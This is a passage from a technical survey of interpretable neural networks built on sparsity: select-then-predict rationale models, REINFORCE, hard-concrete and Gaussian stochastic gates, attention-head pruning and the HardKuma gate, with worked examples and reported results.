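# Neural networks made interpretable by built-in sparsity, from hard-concrete and HardKuma gates to sparse weights

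## Models that select their evidence before they predict

A neural network turns an input into an output using learned numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them, and no single weight explains the output. Interpretability research looks for ways to show people what an output depends on. One approach is sparsity, which means setting most of the input words, internal units or weights to zero. Designers multiply each one by a gate, a number from 0 to 1, and train the network to do its task with most gates at 0. The parts whose gates stay above 0 are few enough for a person to read, and the designers offer them as the explanation.

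### Explaining a finished network, or building the explanation in

More often, people train the best network they can and explain it afterwards. These post-hoc methods delete words and measure how the output changes, trace the output's sensitivity back to the input, or fit a small readable model that imitates the large one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made the classic case against them, at least for decisions about bail or medical treatment. Rudin argued that an explanation that agreed with the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in places its reader does not know about.

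Her main example comes from American courts, which use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the score, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can track the score closely even if the score doesn't use race.

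The alternative is a network whose explanation is part of its computation. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a method intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them changes the output. At the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model that routes part of every prediction through a layer of named concepts, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

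Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They give the example of attention, a layer that gives each word a weight. Many researchers read those weights as explanations until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on that reading.

### One beer review, from text to mask to rating

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed the design that most work on selected evidence builds on. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and gives every word a 1 or a 0. A second network, the predictor, then produces the answer from only the words marked 1, which are called the rationale. Together the two networks form a select-then-predict model. Lei and colleagues called them the "generator" and "encoder", and other papers use other names. The model is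 trained on texts and their correct answers, without marked rationales.

Their paper opens with a beer review that illustrates the steps. The reviewer says the beer is not what he expected, but delicious. He praises "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and mentions little carbonation and an aroma of caramel. He gives the beer 5 stars for look and 4 for smell. The model has to predict the rating for look.

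The selector first turns each word into a vector. A recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, then runs over the review forwards and backwards, so the selector's state at "ruby" reflects the words on both sides. From that state, the selector computes the probability that "ruby" belongs to the rationale, and draws a 1 with that probability or a 0 otherwise. The simpler version of the model makes each draw independently, while the other version also bases each probability on the draws already made, which makes it easier to pick whole phrases.

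The list of draws is the mask. If training has gone well, it holds a 1 for each of the six words in "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and a 0 everywhere else. The predictor, a second recurrent network with its own weights, reads only those six words and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Lei and colleagues rescaled the star ratings to that range, so 5 stars is 1.0 and 4 stars is 0.8. For this review, an output near 1.0 is correct, and a reader can see the six words that produced it.

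People are drawn to this design because it guarantees that a word outside the rationale cannot reach the predictor. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion". Attention doesn't provide it, because a word with a small attention weight still contributes to the prediction. Worse, as *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) points out, the network has usually mixed each word's vector with those of its neighbours before it applies attention, so a high weight on "color" may really reflect a "not" three words earlier. The guarantee therefore requires a predictor that computes its own vectors from the selected words alone. The selector can use any amount of context, but if its vectors were passed to the predictor, they would carry information about the excluded words.

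Jain and colleagues concede that the guarantee covers only which text the predictor used, not why the selector chose that text or what the predictor did with it. The selector also reads the whole input before it produces the mask, and critics object that the mask's pattern can pass information to the predictor.

### The price of a word

Training minimises the sum of three costs. In symbols, with the names of the two networks changed to match the terms used here:

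$$\min_{\theta_s,\,\theta_p}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\Big[\;\|f(z,x)-y\|^2\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_t z_t\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|\;\Big]$$

Here x is the review, y its true rating, z the mask, and f(z, x) the predictor's output on the selected words. The selector's weights, θ<sub>s</sub>, determine the probabilities p(z | x), and the predictor's weights are θ<sub>p</sub>. 𝔼 is the average over all masks the selector might draw.

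The first term is the prediction loss, the squared distance between the predicted and the true rating. The second adds λ₁ for every selected word; it is an L0 penalty, meaning that it is proportional to the number of nonzero gates. The third adds λ₂ each time the mask switches between selected and unselected from one word to the next, which favours phrases over scattered words. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, call the third term the fused lasso, its usual name in statistics.

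To extract rationales from the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁, the penalty per selected word, between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂, the penalty per switch, at twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, the six-word phrase about color adds 0.0018 for its words and 0.0012 for its two switches, a total penalty of 0.003. Six isolated words would need twelve switches, for a total of 0.009. If 5 stars is scaled to 1, predicting 4.5 stars for a 5-star review gives a squared error of 0.01. Selecting the phrase therefore lowers the total loss if it moves the prediction from 4.5 stars to nearly 5, while selecting six isolated words for the same improvement would barely lower it.

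As Bastings and colleagues note, without the two penalties nothing stops the selector from passing on the whole input, which leaves an ordinary text classifier with a redundant network in front. More text can help the predictor, and a good predictor can ignore what it does not need. With λ₁ at 0.0003, selecting every word of an average 145-word review adds 0.0435 to the loss, five times the mean squared error (0.0087) of the best full-text network that Lei and colleagues trained.

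The penalties increase the loss for each selected word, but they don't fix the selection rate, which is the share of the text the model selects. Anyone who wants a rate of 10% has to try different values of λ₁ until the model reaches it.

### Why yes-or-no choices are hard to train

Gradient training computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This method fails when the selector uses a random yes-or-no draw to decide whether to keep a word. Suppose the selector gives "ruby" a probability of 0.70, and a small change in the weights would raise it to 0.71. With the same random number behind the draw, the gate almost always comes out as before, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. In the rare case where the gate flips, the loss jumps and the gradient is undefined.

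The average loss over all masks varies smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it exactly instead of sampling masks would take too many runs of the predictor. Each of n words can be in or out, so there are 2<sup>n</sup> masks, and each needs its own run. For a 145-word review, that is about 4 × 10<sup>43</sup> runs.

Lei and colleagues got around this with REINFORCE, an estimator that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Write c(z) for the total cost of a mask. The gradient of the average cost with respect to the selector's weights is a sum over masks of c(z) times the gradient of p(z | x). Since the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, the sum can take another form:

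$$\sum_z c(z)\,\nabla p(z\mid x)\;=\;\sum_z p(z\mid x)\;c(z)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,c(z)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid x)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is again an average over masks, which a few samples can estimate. In practice the selector draws a handful of masks, the predictor runs on each, and each mask receives a loss. The update then pushes down the probability of every sampled mask, hardest for those with the highest loss, so that masks with lower loss become more likely relative to the others. The loss enters the update only as a number, so no gradient has to pass through the sampling step. The predictor's weights have an ordinary gradient for any given mask.

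The estimator is noisy because each mask gets a single loss, however many words it keeps. If only one word in a ten-word mask was useful, all ten still get the same credit, and the differences between them show only over many draws. Jain and colleagues measured the effect in practice by rebuilding the 2016 model on top of BERT, a pretrained language model, and training it from five random starting points on sentences from film reviews, with a fifth of the words kept. The version that selects one continuous stretch of text averaged an F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.71, against 0.90 for a model that read the full text. Its five runs ranged from 0.49 to 0.83, so a single published run is weak evidence of how well the method works.

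Jain and colleagues tuned the two penalties by trying 20 combinations and keeping the best one. In many of the trials, the model never reached the desired length and selected either the whole document or nothing.

Their numbers do come from a paper that promotes a rival method, and they trained only the top two layers of the network. On short news articles, the same model scored a steady 0.85 to 0.89. Bastings and colleagues, who stayed with recurrent networks and beer reviews, reproduced the original results almost exactly. So REINFORCE can work here, but not reliably across datasets. Many later papers keep the two networks and replace the estimator with smooth gates that let gradients through, as *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) does.

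### The datasets and the first results

Three collections of reviews recur in this literature.

**BeerAdvocate** is a website where users rate beers for look, smell, taste, feel (or "palate") and overall quality. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) collected 1.59 million of its reviews in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. Crowd workers did hardly better than chance at labelling which aspect each sentence discusses. Two hired beer experts then labelled every sentence in 1,000 of the reviews and agreed almost perfectly.

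**The Stanford Sentiment Treebank** contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, extracted 215,154 phrases from these sentences and had three people rate each phrase. The ratings are grouped into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The dataset has no marked rationales, but its ratings of single words can be used to check whether a model keeps the words that carry sentiment.

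**The hotel reviews** come from TripAdvisor, with ratings for location, cleanliness and service. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) treated ratings above three stars as positive and below three as negative, and had annotators mark rationales in 200 reviews for each of these aspects. *You Only Forward Once* (2023) reports that the cleanliness rationales are incomplete, covering the concluding sentences but missing others that support the same label.

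Lei and colleagues measured their model's precision on the beer reviews, which is the share of selected words that fall inside sentences about the right aspect. Each model selected 13–14% of the text for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention, highest-weighted words | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
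| Select-then-predict, independent draws | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Select-then-predict, dependent draws | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The model's lead over attention is large, and its rating error stayed close to that of the full-text network even when it kept few words. However, the precision figures look better than they otherwise would for two reasons. First, any word in the right sentence counts as correct, including "the". Second, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, which they picked because the other ratings predicted the target badly. Ratings for different aspects of a beer usually rise and fall together (the average correlation is 63.5%), so a sentence about smell helps to predict the rating for look, and a model trained on all the reviews could reasonably select it. The experiment left out taste because its rating remained too closely tied to the overall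 score.

A second experiment, without such filtering, tested the selection of words on AskUbuntu, a help forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Using the full body of the question gave a mean average precision (a score for how high the right matches rank) of 53.0. Using a selection of 11.6% of the words raised this slightly to 54.6, and using the titles instead gave 60.0. Some of the selected fragments were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but identify a problem well.

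### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the prediction was based on, and plausible if it looks right to people. The two properties are largely independent, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing them is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

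An explanation can also help people without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-marked answers.

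By that standard, the precision figures for beer reviews measure plausibility, because they show that the selected words are on the topic a person would expect. The score that later papers prefer, the overlap between selected words and words that annotators marked, also measures plausibility. In *FR* (2022), a model of the 2016 design gets 97.5% of hotel location ratings right, but its overlap score is only 47.1 out of 100. The overlap score doesn't show whether the model is using evidence that the annotators skipped or picking up something odd.

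Jain and colleagues showed people only extracted snippets and asked them to do the predictor's job on 100 examples from MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions where the task is to say whether a proposed answer is true. People were right 87% of the time with evidence that humans had marked, 65% with a random stretch of text, and 57% with the continuous rationales of the 2016 model, even though the predictor saw only those rationales.

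The exclusion guarantee is thus an argument for faithfulness, and counting marked words can neither confirm nor refute it. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they have to use proxies, whose results vary by task and model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

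## Gates that can be exactly zero

REINFORCE is noisy because all the gates in a mask share a single loss. If a gate could take any value between 0 and 1, the loss would change smoothly with each gate, and every gate would have its own gradient. But a gate close to 0 doesn't exclude anything. A word multiplied by 0.01 still reaches the predictor, and the next layer can multiply it back up by 100. Gates therefore have to reach exactly 0 to guarantee exclusion, but they also have to vary continuously so that each one has a gradient for training.

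In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced gates that can be exactly zero and still be trained by gradient descent. They wanted to make networks smaller, so they put the gates on weights rather than words, but the method works for anything a gate can multiply.

### Shrinking versus counting

The standard penalty for sparsity is L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. An L0 penalty counts the weights that are not zero. If a single weight θ has a task loss of (θ − 2)², its best value for the task is 2. With an L1 penalty of strength 1, the total (θ − 2)² + |θ| is lowest at θ = 1.5, so a useful weight loses a quarter of its size. With an L0 penalty of the same strength, the total is 1 if the weight stays at 2 and 4 if it is deleted, so it stays at 2. If the best value were 0.8 instead, L1 would shrink the weight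 to 0.3. L0 would delete it, because the total would be 0.64 without the weight and at least 1 with it.

In neural networks, an L1 penalty has the further problem that gradient descent does not in practice bring weights to exactly zero, as Yamada and colleagues (2018) note in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*. Someone therefore has to pick a threshold afterwards and remove the weights below it. Penalising the size of gates is no better, since the network can halve a gate and double the weights behind it.

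Counting nonzero weights avoids these problems, but gradient descent can't minimize the count directly. The L0 penalty on a weight is the same at 2, 0.8 and 0.001, and drops only at exactly 0. Its slope is zero everywhere else, so the penalty doesn't push a weight of 0.001 to 0. Trying every combination of kept and deleted weights is as infeasible as trying every mask for a review.

### Draw, stretch, clip

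Louizos and colleagues write each weight as an ordinary number times a random gate. The average number of open gates is the sum of each gate's probability of being open, so a penalty on that average is smooth in the probabilities. The prediction loss is still a problem, because gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no draw.

*Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024), a step-by-step tutorial on the method, lists the older ways around this. Besides REINFORCE, they are the straight-through estimator and the concrete distribution. The straight-through estimator makes the yes-or-no draw but computes the gradient as if the draw were smooth, which biases the gradient. The concrete distribution is a smooth imitation of a coin flip. It has a usable gradient, but its values lie strictly between 0 and 1.

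The hard-concrete distribution of Louizos and colleagues takes a concrete draw, stretches its range a little past both ends, and clips whatever sticks out:

$$u\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1),\qquad s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

$$\bar s=s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s))$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each gate has its own log α, which is adjusted during training. The higher it is, the more often the gate is open. The other three numbers are constants. Louizos and colleagues set the temperature β to 2/3 and the ends of the stretched range to γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. A lower temperature pushes the draws towards the two ends, and at β = 0 the gate becomes a coin flip with no gradient.

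Suppose log α is 0. A draw of u = 0.5 gives s = 0.5, which stretching leaves unchanged, so the gate is half open. A draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.111 and a stretched value of 0.033, so the gate is barely open. With u = 0.1, s is 0.036, the stretched value is −0.057, and clipping sets the gate to exactly 0. By symmetry, u = 0.9 sets the gate to exactly 1.

The gradient can pass because all the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on anything the network learns. Once u is drawn, the gate is an ordinary function of log α. With u held at 0.5, raising log α from 0 to 0.1 moves the gate from 0.5 to 0.545, and the chain rule gives the effect on the loss. Writing a random draw as a smooth function of fixed noise is called reparameterisation. Draws that land in the clipped regions still have no gradient, but other draws of the same gate do, and the average loss over many draws is smooth in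 log α.

### The cost of an open gate

The penalty needs the probability that a gate is not zero, and the formula for the draw supplies it. The clipped gate is above 0 when s is above −γ/(ζ − γ), which is 1/12 with these constants. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into a condition on the noise: log u − log(1 − u) must exceed β log(−γ/ζ) − log α. Noise of this form follows the logistic distribution, whose probabilities are themselves sigmoids, so

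$$P(z\neq 0)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

The expected L0 penalty is the sum of this over all gates, multiplied by the penalty strength λ. (The minus sign inside the logarithm keeps its argument positive, because γ is negative. Botteghi and Fasel's tutorial omits it.) Training can compute this term exactly, without sampling, so the penalty pushes every gate towards zero at every step, even when the gate's sampled value was clipped.

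After training, the noise goes and each gate gets a fixed value:

$$\hat z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

With β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, the formulas give these values:

| log α | Exactly 0 in training | In between | Exactly 1 in training | Gate at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0 |
| −2 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.5 |
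| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 1 |

At log α = 0 the gate is open with probability 0.83, and at −3 with probability 0.20. In the row for −2, the gate is shut in most training draws but slightly open at test time. The fixed gate used at test time is exactly 0 only when log α is below about −2.4, where the gate is open in fewer than 31% of training draws. A network can therefore look sparse during training but not be sparse at test time.

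In their experiments, Louizos and colleagues gave all the weights attached to a unit a shared gate, so that closing it removes the whole unit. They trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. With the same penalty strength for every layer, the network kept 219 pixels, 214 units in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, and misread 1.4% of the test digits. With a separate strength for each layer, it kept 266 pixels, 88 units and 33 units, and its error was 1.8%, the same as for three earlier compression methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a much larger network had an error of 3.83%, against 3.89% for the same network with dropout, the standard technique of switching units off at random during training.

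### Gaussian noise instead of logistic noise

Yamada and colleagues wanted to select input features, meaning columns of a data table such as the activity of individual genes. Their stochastic gate is simpler. Each feature has a learned number μ, and the gate adds Gaussian noise to it and clips the result:

$$z=\min(1,\max(0,\ \mu+\epsilon)),\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad P(z>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

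Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and σ stays fixed during training. At test time the gate is μ clipped to the range from 0 to 1. It is exactly 0 when μ is zero or negative, which means the gate was open in at most half of the training draws.

With σ at 0.5 and μ at its starting value of 0.5, the Gaussian gate is exactly 0 in 16% of draws and exactly 1 in another 16%, nearly the same as a hard-concrete gate at log α = 0. The two groups disagree about which kind of noise is better. Louizos and colleagues had considered clipped Gaussians and thought them a poor imitation of a coin flip, because a Gaussian has one peak rather than two. Yamada and colleagues object that logistic noise produces extreme draws more often than Gaussian noise, which makes the gradients more variable and leads different training runs to select different features. They grant that this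 is harmless when the goal is a smaller network, because it doesn't matter which weights are removed as long as enough are. Selected features used as an explanation, however, should be the same from run to run.

To test this, they trained a network to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, tuned both kinds of gate to keep about six pixels, and repeated the training from 20 random starts. The number of selected pixels had a variance of 3.8 with hard-concrete gates and 1 with Gaussian gates, and the Gaussian selections also overlapped far more from run to run. Accuracy was about the same, at 91.7% and 92.4%. On METABRIC, a set of breast cancer records with 221 features, the Gaussian gates kept two features in all five splits of the data, while the hard-concrete gates kept 14 on average.

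The accuracy measure for METABRIC was the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival, where 0.5 is chance. The Gaussian version scored 0.633, the hard-concrete version 0.615, and the ungated network 0.612. Yamada and colleagues were testing their own method, but the argument about tails is sound and the difference in stability is big enough to take seriously. Neither shows which features are the right ones, however. If two columns of the table are identical, the penalty makes the network drop one, and nothing in the data determines which.

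They also showed that the noise, besides smoothing, lets a closed gate reopen. Without noise, a gate that hits 0 early in training gets no gradient from then on and stays at 0. With noise, the gate still opens now and then, and if the feature turns out to be useful, its μ rises again. In one run on 60 samples, the gate of a feature that mattered shut and then reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data. In simulated regressions where 10 of 64 features mattered, both kinds of random gate found the right features from fewer samples than the noise-free version, which needed fewer than LASSO, the classic L1 method.

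### One mask for all inputs, or one for each context

All the gates so far are constant once training ends, so the network keeps the same pixels for every image and the same genes for every patient. A fixed mask shows which features matter across the dataset, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient got a particular prediction.

*Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) makes masks partly individual. It keeps the Gaussian gate but uses a second network to compute μ from a few context variables, such as a patient's age and sex. The paper illustrates this with handwritten 4s and 9s, rotated in steps of 45 degrees. An upright 4 differs from an upright 9 mostly at the top of the image, and that region moves as the digit turns. A fixed mask has to cover the region at every angle, so it keeps 585 of the 784 pixels. The conditional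 gates, which take the angle as context, keep 247 on average, with practically the same accuracy (98.7% against 98.6%).

For linear regression, Sristi and colleagues prove that the best fixed gate is the average of the best conditional gates. A feature that is essential in a quarter of the contexts and useless in the rest therefore gets a fixed gate probability of 0.25, although the best probability in each context is either 1 or 0. They also prove that conditional gates can always reach a loss at least as low as fixed gates, since conditional gates can ignore the context.

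How much conditional gates help depends on the data. When predicting house prices with location as context, they explained 40% of the variance using 2.7 features on average, while the fixed gates explained 21% using all eight. The advantage was less clear on 4s and 9s, where giving the fixed-gate model the angle as an extra input cut its mask to 149 features, fewer than the conditional gates needed, with a loss of 0.3 points of accuracy. In records of heart disease, a variant that also weights the selected features began to rely on cholesterol at around age 50 for men and after 70 for women. Sristi and colleagues attribute this to the protective effect of oestrogen, which makes the selection plausible but is not evidence that the gates reflect a medical mechanism. Sristi and colleagues list having to tune the penalty strength by trial and error as a limitation.

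A mask that changes with the context also gives the predictor information about that context, which a fixed mask cannot do. This applies even more to select-then-predict models, where the selector computes a new mask for every text. Bastings and colleagues applied the stretch-and-clip method to these models with a different starting distribution. They called the result HardKuma and added a way to steer training to a target selection rate.

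### Pruning attention heads

Gates can also show which parts of a network its performance depends on. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put hard-concrete gates on a transformer, the type of network behind most current translation and language models. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the words. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, had six layers of eight heads. Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each of these 48 heads by its own gate, which was the same for every sentence.

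Voita and colleagues began with a fully trained English–Russian model, added the gates and the L0 penalty, and continued training. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it couldn't take over the functions of deleted encoder heads. Nearly every gate ended up either almost always shut or almost always open. The penalty favors only shut gates. They attribute the open ones to the noise, which makes intermediate gate values unreliable for the network to use.

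On news-type text from the WMT translation benchmark, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the full model's BLEU score of about 30 by 0.15. BLEU measures similarity to human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model.

The pruning helps with interpretation as well as compression because Voita and colleagues had already worked out what many of the heads do. Some put their highest weight on the word directly before or after the current one at least 90% of the time. Others track grammatical relations. The best head for linking a verb to its object picked the right word 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common distance between the two. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. As the penalty rose, the heads with these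 recognisable roles were pruned last, and a model trained on subtitles still had heads for every role with 17 left.

Voita and colleagues' pruned network shows that a few specialised heads are sufficient for translation, but using it to explain the original network is complicated because the two differ in more than the number of heads. The weights kept training during pruning, and some remaining heads took on functions of removed ones. Heads that had tracked neighbouring words, for example, began to track grammar as well.

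They also gated all 144 heads in the model, including those in the decoder, and compared each pruned network with a network of the same layout trained from scratch. These are the WMT results:

| Heads kept | BLEU after pruning | BLEU trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (full model) | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The small networks translate better if they start out large, so the deleted heads may have helped the networks learn, even though they no longer need them.

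Later theory fits this result. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model of attention and finds that heads can be pruned until about one remains for each hidden feature in the data. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites Voita and colleagues as evidence of redundancy. It also cites newer research that learns gates to separate helpful heads from interfering ones, where a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads.

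### Gates on millions of weights

The method needed only 48 gates to delete 38 heads, but gating every weight of a large network takes tens of millions, and its record at that scale is mixed. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran more than 4,000 experiments on a translation transformer and on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs. They compared hard-concrete gates with two other methods. The simpler one, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero during training, a few more at a time.

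On the transformer, the gates were among the best methods at low and moderate sparsity, and they learned to delete more weights in some kinds of layer than in others. At high sparsity, magnitude pruning did best, even though it removed the same fraction of weights from every layer. It also trained 1.24 times faster than the gates.

The gates failed on ResNet-50, where hundreds of runs by Gale and colleagues produced either a network with full accuracy and no sparsity or a sparse network that did little better than guessing. Magnitude pruning with some adjustments removed 80% of the same network's weights and lost only 0.17 points of accuracy, so the network itself did not cause the failure.

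Part of the explanation seems to be that gates behave differently in training and at test time. A weight whose gate is zero in 10% of training draws counts towards the sparsity during training, but its gate is open at test time. When Gale and colleagues put gates on the individual weights of the network that Louizos and colleagues had used for CIFAR-10, they got similar sparsity during training and none afterwards. Runs that did end up sparse lost a lot of accuracy. This makes the original CIFAR-10 result somewhat less impressive, because Louizos and colleagues had reported the savings in computation during training.

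Gale and colleagues say they can't rule out better settings they didn't try. It is also unclear why gates work so well on attention heads and so badly on the weights of ResNet-50. Voita and colleagues had far fewer gates, started from a trained network, and removed parts that were largely redundant. Starting from a trained network seems to explain little of their success, since in preliminary runs it added only 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU over training with the penalty from scratch. The practical lesson is to count the zeros at test time. Gale and colleagues also confirmed that, for individual weights in both networks, training a sparse network from scratch gives worse results than reaching the sparse layout by pruning. Weight-sparse transformers, which researchers train to be readable rather than small, take the removal of individual weights much further.

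### Survival times and stretched rubber

Both kinds of gate are still in use in 2026, mostly on problems much smaller than ResNet-50. In *GRAFT*, Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao (2026) predict how long patients survive, using Gaussian gates on the input features with one mask for all patients. To test the gates, they took the records of 2,232 breast cancer patients and added ten columns of random numbers for every real one. The C-index fell only from 0.673 to 0.669 with the gates, but from 0.676 to 0.618 without them, below the 0.631 that a plain linear model scored on the same noisy table.

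On the original table, then, the gates gained nothing. They helped only when there were many irrelevant columns to remove, and random columns are the easiest kind to filter out because they have no relation to survival or to the real features. A measurement that only correlates with the true cause would be much harder to filter out. The full model also did poorly on a set of HIV patients in which only about 92 people had the event it was meant to predict. It scored 0.730 there, while a standard linear survival model scored 0.764. Ashhad and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of events, because their method for filling in unknown survival times doesn't work with so few. They recommend simpler models when fewer than about 10% of patients have the event.

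In mechanics, gates can reduce a network to a formula. Singh, Padmanabha and colleagues (2026) model rubber-like materials in *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification*. They train one network for the average response and two for its lower and upper bounds. Each network takes in a deformation and outputs the energy stored in the material, from which the stresses follow. Every weight has a hard-concrete gate with the constants that Louizos and colleagues chose, and each network shrinks to a short equation that engineers can put straight into simulation software. The equation is the whole model rather than an approximation of a larger network.

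Singh and colleagues changed one part of the method, using random gates only for the first training step and the fixed test-time formula from then on. They say this makes training more stable. It also removes the mismatch that Gale and colleagues ran into, because the network trains with the same gates it uses afterwards. The drawback is that closed gates lose the chance to reopen that Yamada and colleagues described, since the data can't reopen a gate without noise once it reaches zero. This did no visible harm in these experiments, and the average model followed the true stress curve closely. But the data came from a known equation with artificial noise added, and Singh and colleagues leave tests on measured materials to future work.

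## The case for random gates that choose words for each input

A fixed mask can prune a network or select the useful columns of a table, but rationales need a new mask for every text, because the words that determine the prediction for one review may not occur in the next. Bastings and colleagues therefore trained a selector that computes each word's gate from the surrounding text.

Bastings and colleagues have in mind someone who must classify a large collection of documents and check that the classifications make sense. That person can't read everything, so the model should show a short passage that is enough to make the prediction. The 2016 model of Lei and colleagues already did this. Bastings and colleagues kept its two networks and its ability to exclude words completely, but they replaced REINFORCE with ordinary gradients and let the user set the selection rate in advance instead of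 searching for a penalty that produces it.

The gradients through HardKuma gates are unbiased, unlike those of the straight-through estimator, but they are computed for a slightly different model, in which a word can be partly selected rather than only kept or dropped.

### The Kumaraswamy distribution

The gates start from a distribution that Ponnambalam Kumaraswamy published in the *Journal of Hydrology* in 1980, for quantities with a lower and an upper limit. It covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape. Its density, its cumulative function and the inverse of that function are

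$$f(k)=ab\,k^{a-1}(1-k^a)^{b-1},\qquad F(k)=1-(1-k^a)^b,\qquad F^{-1}(u)=\left(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}$$

F(k) is the probability that a draw is at most k. Solving F(k) = u for k gives the inverse, which takes two roots and two subtractions to compute. We can then sample from the distribution by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and putting it into the inverse. The result is a smooth function of a and b for any given u, as reparameterisation requires.

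The better-known Beta distribution has much the same shapes (a bell, a U, a rising curve and a falling curve), but its inverse has no such formula. Nalisnick and Smyth (2016), in *Stick-Breaking Variational Autoencoders*, proposed the Kumaraswamy for neural networks for this reason. Wasserman and Mateos (2024), in *Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution*, found that sampling from a Beta took nearly ten times as long as sampling from a Kumaraswamy. The two distributions are identical if a or b is 1.

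Bastings and colleagues say they preferred the Kumaraswamy distribution to the logistic noise of the hard-concrete gate because they had better intuitions about Beta-like shapes, which go from one peak to two as the parameters a and b change.

Wasserman and Mateos found a practical weakness in how standard software libraries compute this formula. When b is very large, (1 − u)<sup>1/b</sup> is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the draw is exactly 0. When b is about 17 million, this happens in 39% of draws. The gradient for a then becomes infinite and training breaks down. Wasserman and Mateos fix this by rearranging the calculation in logarithms. They tested the fix on image models and recommendation-type problems, so it is unclear how often a word selector would reach such extreme values.

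### Stretching it into HardKuma

Kumaraswamy draws never reach 0 or 1. Bastings and colleagues apply the stretch and the clip of the hard-concrete gate, and call the result HardKuma:

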